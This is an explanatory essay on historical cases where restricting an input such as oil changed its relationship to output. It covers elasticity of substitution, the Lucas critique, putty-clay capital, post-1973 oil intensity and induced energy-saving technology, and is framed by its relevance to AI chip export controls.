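# Historical cases where restricting an input changed its relationship to output, and how far they apply to AI compute

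## What does it mean for the link between an input and output to change?

An input is anything used to make something else, such as labour, machinery, fuel or fertiliser. Output is what gets made, whether measured in tonnes of wheat or as a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. Some inputs have risen and fallen in step with output for decades. When governments, cartels or wartime enemies have made such an input scarce, the people who depended on it have had to ask whether output would fall too. Oil importers faced this question in the 1970s, as did Soviet computer makers under Western export controls. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments restrict sales of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, while many forecasts assume a fixed link between computing power and what the models can do.

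In some of these episodes, output continued with much less of the input, and in others it fell along with the input. In a third group, output only seemed to depend less on the input, because someone was still getting it by another route. We need a few terms to distinguish these cases.

Input intensity is the amount of an input used per unit of output, for example barrels of oil per $1,000 of GDP. If intensity stays constant, a 20% cut in the input means a 20% cut in output. If intensity falls from 1.0 to 0.8, output can stay the same despite the same cut. But intensity can also fall while output falls. A factory that loses half its fuel and lowers its intensity from 1.0 to 0.8 still produces 37.5% less than before.

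The ratio depends on the production function, the rule that gives the most output a firm can get from each combination of inputs with a given technology. A firm moves along the function when it changes its mix of inputs using methods it already has, while an invention changes the function itself. Feder (2025) distinguishes two kinds of change to the function: a parallel shift, in which the firm needs proportionally less of every input for the same output, and a rotation, which favours one input over another.

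### Cutting a small input by a tenth

How much a cut in an input reduces output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If fuel becomes 1% more expensive relative to a firm's other inputs, and the firm responds by using 0.5% less fuel relative to them, the elasticity is 0.5. At an elasticity of 0, the firm cannot use less of the input relative to the others, as with a lorry that needs one driver whatever drivers cost. At an elasticity of 1, the fall in relative use offsets the rise in relative price, so the input's share of total cost stays constant.

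The standard formula that carries this number is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. For energy and everything else it reads:

Y^ρ = α^(1−ρ) · E^ρ + (1−α)^(1−ρ) · X^ρ, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, E is energy, X is all other inputs combined, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which fixes the exponent ρ. With suitable units, α is energy's share of total cost at the start. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = E^α · X^(1−α), apart from a constant multiplier. As σ approaches 0, it becomes the Leontief function, Y = min{E/α, X/(1−α)}, where output is limited by whichever input is scarcer relative to its share.

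*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee, Bayer and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula to estimate how ending Russian energy imports would affect Germany. It sets α at 0.04, because gas, oil and coal made up about 4% of German national expenditure, and cuts energy by 10% while holding the other inputs constant. If the elasticity is 1, output falls by 4% of 10%, or 0.4%. If the elasticity is 0, meaning inputs must be used in fixed proportions, output falls by the full 10%, because a tenth of the country's workers and machines stand idle without energy.

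The values in between are less obvious. The table applies the formula to the 10% cut and to a 50% cut, again with a 4% starting share. The last column gives energy's share of total cost after the 10% cut, assuming each input's price equals what an extra unit of it adds to output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output loss, energy cut by 10% | Output loss, energy cut by 50% | Energy's cost share after the 10% cut |
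|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 29% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 4% |

For a 10% cut in an input, an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 gives almost the same loss of output as an elasticity of 1, although 0.1 looks very close to fixed proportions. For a 50% cut, the loss is much larger at 0.1 than at 1. An economy can therefore cope with a mild restriction and still lose a lot of output under a severe one, so a mild episode is weak evidence about the effects of a severe one.

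The last column matters because cost shares are easier to observe than elasticities. Bachmann and colleagues use it to approximate the output loss as roughly the starting share times the cut, plus half the rise in the share times the cut. When an input that is hard to replace runs short, its price rises so much that its share of cost grows. Their *Appendix to "What if?"* (2022) uses this to argue against the worst case, strict fixed proportions, in which any cut would raise energy's share of all spending to 100% and drop the price of labour and machinery to zero. It calls that nonsensical for a whole economy and treats an elasticity of 0.04 as the lowest worth considering.

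Bachmann and colleagues accept that many industrial processes need inputs in fixed proportions, but deny that this is true of a whole country. When a domestic plant cannot run without gas, its customers can import the product, and over a few years production moves towards goods that need less energy. They acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of the elasticity for very large changes in the mix of inputs. This is a weakness in their argument, because the table shows that the elasticity matters most when the changes are large.

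### Four ways for intensity to fall

Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of tiles a year and burns 100 units of fuel, so its fuel intensity is 1.0 unit per tonne. The government then rations fuel, and some years later the factory's recorded intensity is 0.8. Four different histories could explain that figure.

The managers may have substituted other inputs for fuel. They wrap the kilns in more insulation and pay extra staff to stack tiles so that no kiln is fired half empty. The factory makes its 100 tonnes with 80 units of fuel, but uses more labour and material. None of this required an invention. The managers could have done it years earlier, but fuel was cheap.

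Technology may have improved. If an engineer designs a kiln that captures heat from cooling tiles, and the factory now makes 100 tonnes with 80 units of fuel and no more of anything else, the production function has shifted. This doesn't show that rationing caused the invention, since the engineer might have designed the kiln anyway.

Intensity can also change because the product mix changes. Suppose a tonne of floor tiles takes 1.2 units of fuel and a tonne of wall tiles takes 0.6. A factory whose output is two thirds floor tiles has an intensity of 1.0. If floor tiles fall to one third of output, intensity falls to 0.8, although the factory fires each kind of tile as before. Economists call this a composition effect. In a whole country, it often means that the goods that take more fuel are now made abroad.

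The factory may also not have cut its fuel use at all. It may still burn 100 units, 80 from the official ration and 20 obtained illegally, while its accounts record only the 80. This is called leakage. Exempt suppliers, old stocks and third countries can create the same gap between recorded and actual use without anyone breaking the law.

An investigator would do best to check for leakage first, since it can make all other calculations worthless. They can check the books against ash, exhaust and exporters' sales records. Suppose these reveal 5 hidden units, so that true intensity is 0.85. The investigator then works out intensity for each product and recombines the results using the old proportions of floor and wall tiles. If that gives 0.92, leakage accounts for 0.05 of the recorded drop of 0.20, and the product mix for 0.07. Only the remaining 0.08 is a change in how people make tiles.

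Splitting that 0.08 between substitution and technology is harder. Substitution shows up elsewhere in the accounts as more labour, more insulation and a higher cost per tile at the old prices. A new technology should lower fuel use without those increases. The investigator also needs a comparison, either with the years before rationing or with similar factories that had unrestricted fuel. If intensity was already falling by 2% a year, it would reach 0.82 after ten years even without a restriction.

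Price and fuel records alone are not enough to tell whether the link between fuel and output changed. Suppose fuel becomes 56% more expensive relative to tiles while fuel use per tile falls from 1.0 to 0.8. These numbers fit either an elasticity of 0.5 with unchanged technology or an elasticity of 0 with kilns that get 25% more out of each unit of fuel. In the next shortage, the factory could cut its fuel use per tile again without new technology in the first case, but would have to wait for another invention in the second. To choose between these explanations, the investigator needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the kilns or data from factories that had the same technology but faced different prices.

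### Throttles, tax credits and the word "structural"

The tile factory's old ratio of fuel to output may have held for thirty years, but that doesn't make it a law. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained why in 1944, using a car as an example. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relationship between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. That relationship may be all a driver needs to hold a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction, by contrast, describe parts of the mechanism and hold whatever happens to the other parts.

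Haavelmo called this quality autonomy, and considered a relationship more autonomous the wider the range of changes it survives. Later economists usually say "structural", a term that is incomplete unless the changes are named. The throttle relationship is structural with respect to moving the pedal but not with respect to engine wear. Likewise, a factory's fuel ratio may hold as orders grow, since a tenth more tiles needs about a tenth more fuel, but fail under rationing.

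A long and close correlation can even come from a relationship with almost no autonomy. Suppose that labour, machinery and fuel at a factory all double every ten years, and output doubles with them. A chart of output against any one of the three is then a straight line. If someone now halves the fuel and leaves labour and machinery unchanged, the line implies that output halves. But if fuel is 4% of cost, the table above gives a loss of 2.7% at an elasticity of 1 and 29% at 0.1. Data from the years of joint growth couldn't show which figure was right, because fuel never changed by itself. Haavelmo drew a related distinction between potential influence, the effect a factor would have if it changed, and factual influence, the effect it had in a particular set of data. An input that has never run short may have a large potential influence but no factual influence.

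Firms, unlike Haavelmo's car, form expectations about the future, and the American economist Robert Lucas based a more specific objection on that fact in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. The equations in these models summarise decisions that households and firms make based on their expectations. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so people decide differently and the numbers in the equations change. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model could therefore forecast the next few months very well and still be useless for working out what a different policy would do. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

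One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier studies of its effect had assumed that firms regard each tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated what happens if firms know that the credit comes and goes. A firm that expects it to vanish next year has a strong reason to buy now, while the credit makes machines cheaper. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, a credit that is frequent but always short-lived raises the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. These differences come entirely from what firms expect, since the factories, machines and tax rate are the same in every case.

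Restrictions on an input cause the same difficulty in the opposite direction. Managers who think an embargo will end by spring run down their stocks and wait, while those who think it is permanent order new kilns. The response measured during a short embargo is therefore a poor guide to the response to a long one. Managers who see a restriction coming will also stock up beforehand, which distorts the records from before and during it.

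Under the critique, one part of a coefficient can survive a change of policy while another does not, as Lucas's own model of inflation shows. Each supplier sees the price of the good it sells but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects stronger demand for that good or general inflation. The response of output to an unexpected price rise is then the product of two numbers. The first is how readily suppliers can shift production and work between today and tomorrow, which depends on things like how well goods keep, and Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. The second is the fraction of price variation that comes from particular markets and not from general inflation. If the two sources have equal variance, that fraction is one half. If the variance of general inflation quadruples, the fraction falls to one fifth and output responds 60% less to the same unexpected price rise, with no change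 in anyone's technology.

He also noted that technological change, like policy, can make coefficients drift, because it moves production functions. For restricted inputs, the two causes need separate treatment. Chemistry determines the heat needed to turn clay into tile, whatever managers expect, but the amount of fuel a factory burns above that minimum depends heavily on its managers.

### Before and after the kiln is built

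Even willing managers cannot change everything at once. *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Johansen, 1959) proposed a compromise between theories that assumed fixed proportions of labour and capital and theories that let firms vary them freely. In this model, a firm can choose among different combinations of the two when it adds capacity, but each machine, once installed, needs the same amount of labour for the rest of its life.

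Economists call such capital putty-clay because it is like clay that can take any shape before firing but is rigid afterward. Casey (2017) applies the idea to energy. In this model, producers turn raw capital into goods with a given energy efficiency. Research can make later goods more efficient, but producers can't substitute between energy and other inputs while a good is in operation. Gilchrist, Martinez and Rickard (2024) point out that power plants, factories and transport networks last a long time and are costly to alter, whereas most models of the green transition let firms adjust their capital quickly. Such models probably understate how long carbon taxes and clean-energy subsidies take to work and how much they cost.

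Suppose the tile factory has 20 kilns and replaces one each year, and that new kilns need 0.6 units of fuel per tonne where the old ones need 1.0. The factory's average fuel use per tonne falls by 0.02 a year and reaches 0.8 after ten years. Someone measuring in the first year would find that the factory could barely cut its fuel use per tonne, while someone measuring in the tenth would find that it could cut it a good deal, though the same kilns were on sale throughout. This delay also makes it hard to distinguish substitution from better technology by checking whether fuel use per tonne rises again once fuel is plentiful. The ten efficient kilns will keep running after rationing ends, so a lasting fall may reflect only past purchases.

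Estimates for energy are consistent with this. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of about 2,000 estimates in which a 10% price rise goes with 2.4% less energy use within a year and about 6% less over longer periods. Part of the long-run reduction may come from resources moving between industries, which also takes time.

Ignoring the difference can lead to a large error about a policy's effects, even in a model that fits the past. Energy use barely responds to price within a country over time, but it differs a lot between countries with different prices. *Models of energy use* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 1997) compares two models that reproduce both facts. One is a putty-clay model. The other is a putty-putty model, in which firms can still adjust capital after installation, at a cost, and energy and capital are strong complements (a firm needs more of both together) however long the firm has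 to adjust. A tax that doubles the price of energy reduces long-run output by 33% in the putty-putty model and by 5.3% in the putty-clay model.

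## What happened to oil use per dollar of GDP after 1973?

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their oil output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries that had backed Israel in that month's war. The real international price of oil roughly tripled by 1974. It doubled again over 1979 and 1980, after the Iranian revolution disrupted one of the world's largest exporters, and stayed high until 1986, when it fell to more than 70% below its 1980 peak. *What Is the Temporal Path of the GDP Elasticity of Energy Consumption* (Liddle, 2022) therefore treats 1974–85 as the crisis period.

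Oil use per dollar of GDP changed much more than world output, which kept growing, but more slowly. *Oil Intensity* (Rühl and Erker, 2021) reports that world GDP growth fell from an average of 5.3% a year before the first shock to a low of 0.6%, and from 4.3% before the second to 0.4% in 1982.

### From 0.97 barrels to 0.43

World oil use per dollar of GDP peaked in 1973 and had fallen 56% by 2019, from 0.97 to 0.43 barrels per $1,000 of GDP (in 2015 prices). Until 1973 the world economy was becoming more dependent on oil, as cheap oil from the Middle East replaced coal in power stations, heating and factories, and the spread of cars added demand. Oil became the world's largest fuel in 1964 and supplied half of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or other forms) by 1973.

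From 1984 the decline followed a nearly straight line, at about 0.0095 barrels, or 1.5 litres, a year. Rühl and Erker calculate that 61% of the total fall came after 1984. That puts intensity in 1984 at about 0.76, so in the eleven years after the 1973 peak it fell by about 0.019 barrels a year, twice the later pace. The speed also varied within the later period:

| Period | Average yearly fall, barrels per $1,000 of GDP | Real oil price |
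|---|---|---|
| 1973–84 | 0.019 | Tripled, doubled, then began to fall |
| 1984–90 | 0.011 | Collapsed in 1986 |
| 1991–97 | 0.008 | Fairly stable |
| 2001–04 | under 0.006 | Began to climb |
| 2005–08 | 0.016 | Climbed past the 1980 record |

Rühl and Erker conclude that price has not been the main driver of oil use per dollar of GDP since the mid-1980s. The fall in 1984–90, when oil was getting cheaper, supports their conclusion. But the fastest fall since 1984 came in 2005–08, when prices were rising sharply, so price probably still had some influence.

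A straight line explains 99.4% of the variation in the world's oil use per dollar of GDP from 1984 to 2019. When Rühl and Erker fitted lines to the early part of the series and forecast the rest, the average error was 1.7% one year ahead and 5.1% fourteen years ahead. A constant percentage decline of about 1.7% a year fits the world data equally well, but the straight line fits better for the European Union and for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The choice matters for forecasts because the straight line reaches zero in the 2060s, while a constant percentage decline never does.

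*Up the Down Staircase* (2020), a study by the consultancy LEI, disputes that oil intensity fell smoothly. It describes large steps down after which intensity never fully recovers. Rühl and Erker report that they could not reproduce the intensity data in the 2019 version of the study.

### Power stations first, cars later

Users first replaced oil where they could burn another fuel. Refineries produce a heavy leftover called residual fuel oil, which goes mainly to power stations. Dargay, Gately and Huntington (2007), in *Price and Income Responsiveness of World Oil Demand, by Product*, found that most of the cuts in oil demand after 1973–74 came from switching away from this product, especially in OECD countries. Its share of world oil demand fell from 28% in 1973 to 12% in 2006. Combining those shares with Rühl and Erker's oil-intensity line suggests that residual oil accounts for about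 half of the fall in intensity by 2006.

Power companies could switch from oil to coal, natural gas and nuclear energy, and governments pushed them to do so. In *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, Pielke describes a 1978 US law that made coal the primary fuel for new power plants. Dargay and colleagues estimate that in OECD countries, a 10% rise in the crude price to a new record eventually reduces the use of residual oil by about 13%, but reduces the use of all other oil products by only about 4%.

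Transport changed more slowly because a petrol engine can't burn coal. Drivers could travel less or buy a more efficient car, but most of the cars on the road in 1974 had years of use left. Pump prices also rose by a smaller proportion than crude prices, because they include taxes and refining costs that did not move with crude. Dargay and colleagues show that consumer prices for residual oil varied much more than those for other products. Demand for those other products dipped after each shock, then grew almost as fast as income from the mid-1980s.

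Transport did eventually use less oil per dollar of GDP, at least in the United States. By Pielke's figures, petrol use per dollar of GDP there was roughly constant from 1950 into the 1970s and has since fallen by about 70%, as driving grew more slowly than GDP and cars used less fuel per mile. The World Bank's *How do current oil market conditions differ*, a comparison with the 1970s, attributes most of the worldwide fall in oil intensity to government fuel-economy standards and a smaller part to the switch away from heavy fuel oil, but gives no breakdown to support this. The product figures up to 2006 fit Dargay and colleagues' view better.

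### A weaker link between energy and growth

Total energy use also became less responsive to economic growth. Economists measure this with the GDP elasticity of energy demand, the percentage by which energy use rises when GDP rises by 1%. For 22 OECD countries, Liddle's four estimates for 1960–73 lie between 0.74 and 1.16, and six for 1986–2019 lie between 0.26 and 0.52. Based on these estimates and earlier research, Liddle concludes that the elasticity fell from about 1 to between 0.5 and 0.6.

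With an elasticity of 1, energy use doubles when GDP doubles, and energy intensity stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, energy use rises by 41% when GDP doubles, and intensity falls by 29%. Intensity can therefore keep falling for decades while the elasticity stays at 0.5. If GDP grows by 3% a year, that elasticity lowers intensity by about 1.5% a year.

Liddle repeated the elasticity estimate for 28 countries over successive 15-year windows after 1986 to check for further change. The results averaged 0.5 and showed no steady drift. The evidence for a drop between the two periods is weaker, because the early estimates use only 14 years of data, and one has a margin of error from 0.15 to 1.80. A study of 99 countries, which Liddle disputes, found an elasticity of about 0.7 throughout 1971–2010.

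The link between oil use and GDP loosened mainly in rich countries. *The Asymmetric Effects of Changes in Price and Income* (Gately and Huntington, 2001) used data for 96 countries from 1971 to 1997. It estimated that, in the long run, a 1% rise in income raised energy and oil demand by about 0.55% in the OECD and by about 1% in oil exporters and fast-growing developing countries.

### Why cheap oil did not bring demand back

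World oil use per dollar of GDP fell by 15% between 1980 and 1985, even though the real price of oil fell by more than 40%, which should have helped restore demand. Oil consumption took nine years to return to its 1979 level.

Several economists proposed that oil demand works like a ratchet, with high prices leading to savings that lower prices don't reverse. A homeowner who insulates the attic when oil is expensive doesn't remove the insulation when oil gets cheaper, and engineers still know how to build more efficient engines. Gately and Huntington plotted American oil demand against price and found that the price falls of 1981–86 did not undo the savings of 1973–74 and 1978–80.

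Dargay and colleagues measured how oil demand responded to price in 30 OECD countries from 1971 to 2006, separating record highs, price cuts, and recoveries that stayed below the old record. A 10% rise to a new record eventually lowered total oil demand by about 5%, whereas a 10% cut raised it by only about 2%. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that demand responded equally to all three kinds of price change. The difference was largest for residual oil, as one would expect if it came from coal and nuclear plants replacing oil-fired ones.

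The main objection to the ratchet is that equipment such as insulation and engines wears out. If oil stays cheap, owners have less reason to pay for efficiency when they replace it, so the efficiency gains should erode over a few decades. A strict ratchet also implies, absurdly, that repeated price swings would drive oil use towards zero.

Steady technical progress could also make the data resemble a ratchet, even if people respond equally to price rises and cuts. If engineers make oil-using equipment a little more efficient every year, whatever the price, this progress adds to the fall in demand when prices rise and hides the recovery when they fall. James Griffin and Craig Schulman made this argument in 2005 and recommended allowing for changes over time that affect all countries alike.

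*OECD Oil Demand Dynamics* (Hogan, 1993) had already compared the two explanations. Hogan found that a simple model in which demand responds equally to price rises and cuts did not fit the data of the 1980s, and tests of the ratchet gave ambiguous results. A model with equal responses plus a steady trend of oil conservation, unrelated to price, compared favourably with the alternatives. It implied that even at constant prices, oil intensity would fall through the 1990s while total oil use grew. Rühl and Erker point out that both happened.

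Later events offer another, imperfect test. In 2007, Dargay and colleagues, whose model had a ratchet but no steady trend, projected that the world would use 138 million barrels of oil a day in 2030 if the real price stayed at about $70. That implies about 123 million in 2025 if demand grew smoothly. The International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2026) puts demand in May 2025 at about 103 million. Part of the gap exists because world GDP grew more slowly than the 4% a year they assumed and prices did not stay at $70. Still, an error of this size suggests that their model missed some continuing savings in oil use.

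Rühl and Erker try to explain the saving, which a price-independent trend only describes, by looking at the equipment that burns oil. A power company can often run a coal plant instead of an oil one, but a family with a petrol car or an oil boiler can't switch fuels until it replaces the machine. As power stations used less oil, cars and homes accounted for a growing share of the remaining demand, so total demand became less sensitive to both price rises and price falls. Rühl and Erker estimate that a 10% fall in the oil price went with about 1.5% more demand in 1984–88 and less than 0.7% more in 2014–16.

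They add that globalisation made the decline smooth. Manufacturers sell cars and boilers in competitive world markets and households replace them fairly often, so improvements spread quickly, whereas power stations and chemical plants are fewer and larger, last longer, and depend more on government decisions. Consistent with this, a straight line fits oil use per dollar best in homes and transport and worst in petrochemicals. Oil intensity has also converged since the 1980s in the United States, the European Union and China, which together use nearly half the world's oil.

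This account explains why price mattered less, but it is weaker on why the saving continued, because a lack of alternatives to petrol doesn't make new cars more efficient. Rühl and Erker also concede that convergence is hard to see among countries at different income levels.

The decline in oil intensity can slow, as it did in the United States after shale oil production grew. US oil intensity fell by 0.012 barrels a year in 1984–2011 but by only 0.003 in 2012–19, as buyers moved to less efficient SUVs and pickup trucks. In the rest of the world, the annual decline slowed only from 0.010 to 0.008 barrels. Since shale lowered oil prices everywhere, Rühl and Erker infer that the US decline slowed more because Americans had stopped expecting oil to be scarce. They have no direct measure of those expectations, but their explanation fits Lucas's point that behaviour depends on what people expect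 a policy or shortage to do next.

### Other fuels, other industries, better machines

Oil intensity can fall without anyone using less energy if other fuels replace oil. It equals oil's share of energy multiplied by energy used per dollar of GDP. Oil's share of primary energy fell from 50% in 1973 to 33% in 2019, a drop of about a third. Oil intensity fell to 44% of its peak, which implies that energy used per dollar also fell by about a third, since two thirds of two thirds is 44%. By this arithmetic, the switch to other fuels accounts for about half the decline. The IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026) reports a larger fall in energy used per dollar, to roughly half its 1980 level, which would make it the larger cause.

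Changes in energy use per dollar still reflect both more efficient machines and changes in what economies produce. Energy use per dollar rises as economies industrialise and falls as they move from industry to services. Rühl and Erker cite the shift of world GDP towards services as one cause of falling oil intensity, and Pielke cites it as one cause of falling fossil fuel use per dollar in the United States, but neither quantifies its effect.

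Liddle doubts that a gradual move to services did much, because he expects such a move to lower the GDP elasticity steadily, and he finds no steady fall after 1986. This argument is only partly convincing, because a services share that rises steadily with income can produce a constant elasticity below 1, which is what he finds.

Industry moving abroad can't explain the decline in world oil intensity, which fell by 0.0095 barrels a year, compared with 0.0091 in the OECD. A chemical plant that closes in Germany and reopens in China lowers German oil intensity, but the world still uses the oil. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) describes such closures happening now in the European Union, Japan and South Korea under competition from American and Chinese producers.

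### How much of the fall came from the shocks?

In *Oil Demand and Technical Progress*, Huntington (2009) studied demand for all oil products except residual fuel oil in 30 OECD countries from 1971 to 2005. He separated the effect of record prices from a steady trend and from other changes common to all countries. He estimated that record prices reduced demand by an average of 0.82% a year, about five times the 0.16% reduction from the steady trend. He interprets the effect of record prices as technical progress that those prices induced.

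However, Huntington compares a long-run price effect with a short-run trend. In his equation, demand closes only about 6.6% of the gap to its long-run level each year, so he divides the coefficient on a record price by 0.066 to find its long-run effect. He does not do the same for the trend. Dividing 0.16% by 0.066 gives a long-run trend of about 2.4% a year, which would be larger than the price effect. His equation is evidence for both causes but not for his ranking of them.

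By simple arithmetic on the world series, the shocks could account for anywhere from about a fifth to all of the 0.54 barrels saved by 2019, depending mostly on whether they also started the steady decline. If the steady decline of 0.0095 barrels a year would have started in 1973 without them, intensity would have been about 0.53 in 2019 instead of 0.43, so the shocks would account for only 0.10 barrels of the saving. If intensity would otherwise have stayed at its 1973 peak, they account for all of it.

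Some evidence suggests that the oil shocks reduced oil use per dollar of GDP. American petrol use per dollar was flat for two decades and began to fall in the 1970s, and Liddle's elasticity estimate drops over the same years. Other evidence points to causes unrelated to the shocks. Between 1977 and 1990, Chinese income per head grew by 7.7% a year and oil use per head by only 0.9%, even though Dargay and colleagues note that China was largely isolated from the world oil market. *World oil demand's shift toward faster growing and less price-responsive products* (Dargay and Gately, 2010) found that the collapse of the Soviet Union substantially reduced oil use there. The rise in world oil intensity before 1973 also could not have continued indefinitely, since much of it came from oil replacing coal.

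The evidence is strongest that the oil shocks led power stations to switch away from oil and made oil use per dollar of GDP fall faster up to 1984. The shocks probably also contributed to the later decline, but these data can't show how much.

### The decline since 2019

The World Bank's series goes to 2022, when the world used 0.05 tonnes of oil per unit of GDP, down from 0.12 in 1970. If the unit is $1,000, the 2022 figure equals about 0.37 barrels, close to the 0.38 that Rühl and Erker's line gives for that year.

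World oil demand rose by 0.7% in 2025, or 0.65 million barrels a day, less than half the average yearly increase of 2010–19, according to the IEA. If world GDP grew by about 3%, oil use per dollar of GDP fell by a little over 2%. A straight-line trend, falling by the same amount each year, implied a drop of about 2.6%, because the same amount is a larger percentage of a smaller total. A constant percentage decline implied about 1.7%. The 2025 estimate lies between the two, so one year of data can't show which trend fits better. Advanced economies used about 4% less oil in 2025 than in 2019.

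China provides the clearest sign of change in transport. Its GDP grew by 20% between 2021 and 2025, which the IEA says would usually have raised fuel use by at least 10–15%. Transport oil use stayed roughly flat, so it fell by about a sixth per dollar of GDP in four years. The main reasons were electric vehicles, lorries running on natural gas, and high-speed rail. Rühl and Erker wrote in 2021 that the move to cleaner energy had no discernible effect on global oil markets, and that transport would be hard to change until drivers had an alternative to oil, which Chinese drivers now have.

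Figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, world demand fell to 97.9 million barrels a day in May, 5.3 million less than a year earlier. In July, the IEA expected demand to pass 2025 levels by October.

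## Did expensive oil bring about oil-saving technology?

Oil use per dollar of GDP fell faster after 1973, but we can't tell from that alone whether people invented new ways to save oil or adopted existing ones. In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists have since tested this idea on the oil shocks, using national accounts, patent records and old mail-order catalogues. They mostly measured energy savings in general, because other fuels became more expensive too.

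### Working out technology from cost shares

*Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) estimates how efficiently the American economy used fossil fuel in each year from 1949 to 2009. The method needs data on output, capital, labour, and the quantity and price of fossil energy (oil, coal and natural gas combined). The paper leaves out fuel for private cars, because GDP does not include the trips people make in them.

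They start from the CES function, but give it separate technology terms for energy and for everything else:

Y = [(1−γ) · (A · K^0.3 · L^0.7)^ρ + γ · (B · E)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is capital, L is labour, E is fossil energy, γ is a fixed weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other two inputs combined. A measures how much the economy gets from its capital and labour, and B how much it gets from its energy. A 10% rise in B raises output as much as using 10% more fossil energy would.

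Nobody can observe B directly, but prices provide a way to infer it. If markets are competitive, a unit of energy costs what it adds to output. Energy's share of national income, s, then equals γ · (B · E / Y)^ρ, which rearranges to:

B = (Y / E) · (s / γ)^(1/ρ)

Y, E and s come from the national accounts, and γ only rescales the result, so anyone who knows σ can calculate B for every year.

To estimate σ, Hassler and colleagues assume that the technology terms A and B each grow at a steady average rate with random yearly deviations, and they choose the σ that fits the data while keeping those deviations small. Their estimate is 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 0.03. Within a single year, then, American producers used energy in nearly fixed proportions to capital and labour.

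The estimate is so low because energy's share of income rose and fell with its price, as happens when an input is hard to replace. Hassler and colleagues show that if the elasticity were 0.8, firms should have cut their energy use sharply in 1973. They didn't, so the formula fits the data only if B collapsed, meaning that firms suddenly became less efficient at using energy. When prices fell in the 1990s, B would have had to jump by 350% in one year. These implausible swings disappear only at elasticities below about 0.05.

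### Three years or seventy

With σ set at 0.02, Hassler and colleagues obtain a smooth series for B. Its growth rose around the first oil shock, from 0.15% a year before 1973 to 2.44% a year afterwards. The table lists their growth rates for shorter periods and, based on those rates, how long an economy with strictly fixed proportions would take to recover from a lasting cut in energy.

| Period | Fossil fuel price | Yearly growth of energy-saving technology | Years to regain output after a 10% cut | Years to regain output after a 50% cut |
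|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–73 | Falling | 0.15% | 70 | 460 |
| 1973–81 | Rising steeply | 3.69% | 2.9 | 19 |
| 1982–98 | Falling | 1.80% | 5.9 | 39 |
| Late 1990s to 2009 | Rising | 2.35% | 4.5 | 30 |

If energy and other inputs are used in fixed proportions, a 10% cut in energy lowers output by 10%. Output returns to its old level once energy efficiency has risen by about 11%. That takes about 3 years at the 1973–81 rate of efficiency growth and about 70 years at the pre-1973 rate. If the higher price caused the faster growth, a planner in 1972 who assumed the old rate would continue would have greatly overestimated how long recovery would take.

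Full recovery requires more than regaining the old level of output, because output would have grown in the meantime. If it would have grown by 3% a year without the cut, an economy growing at 3.69% a year needs about 16 years to catch up. At 2.35%, it never catches up unless it gets more energy.

The growth rates for these periods are approximate. A page from an older draft, left by mistake in the 2012 paper, gives 0.65% a year before 1973 and 2.24% after. At 0.65%, recovery from a 10% cut takes 16 years, not 70. The general pattern is the same in the published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, where Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) again find a very low short-run elasticity and report that energy-saving technology "took off when the oil shocks hit". Their companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), reuses the published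 series, in which B stays almost constant from 1949 to 1973 and then rises fast.

### What it costs to save energy

Faster energy saving seems to have come at a price. In the 2012 paper, A grew quickly while B stagnated, then slowed around 1970 as B sped up, until the mid-1980s. After smoothing out short-term fluctuations, Hassler and colleagues estimate that:

growth of B = 2.26 − 1.23 × growth of A (both in % a year)

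For example, if A's growth falls from 1.5% to 0.5% a year, B's growth rises from about 0.4% to 1.6%. They interpret this as the result of a limited supply of researchers, since engineers who work on saving fuel are not working on saving labour.

In normal times, this trade would greatly reduce output growth. A 1% improvement in the use of an input raises output by roughly that input's share of cost. If energy's share is 5%, giving up one percentage point of growth in A lowers output growth by about 0.95 points, while the extra 1.23 points of growth in B raise it by only about 0.06. The two effects balance when energy's share reaches 45%. Hassler and colleagues derive the same figure for the share that oil would eventually reach if it were the only source of energy.

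The evidence for this trade-off is much weaker than the evidence that B took off. Yearly shocks to the two technologies are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.08 by the paper's figures, so the estimated relationship depends on a few slow swings in sixty years of data. One of those swings is the general productivity slowdown of the 1970s, which may have had other causes. It is also hard to see why profit-seeking firms would have accepted this trade-off when energy's share of income was far below 45%.

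In later versions, saving energy requires giving up much less growth in A. The parameter values in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, which come from the published article, imply that giving up one point of growth in A yields roughly 12 to 14 points of growth in B. The long-run share of fossil fuel is therefore lower, at a little below 10% in the 2019 version by Hassler and colleagues. These versions still have a trade-off, but the 2012 paper probably greatly overstated it.

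### How much of the series is technology?

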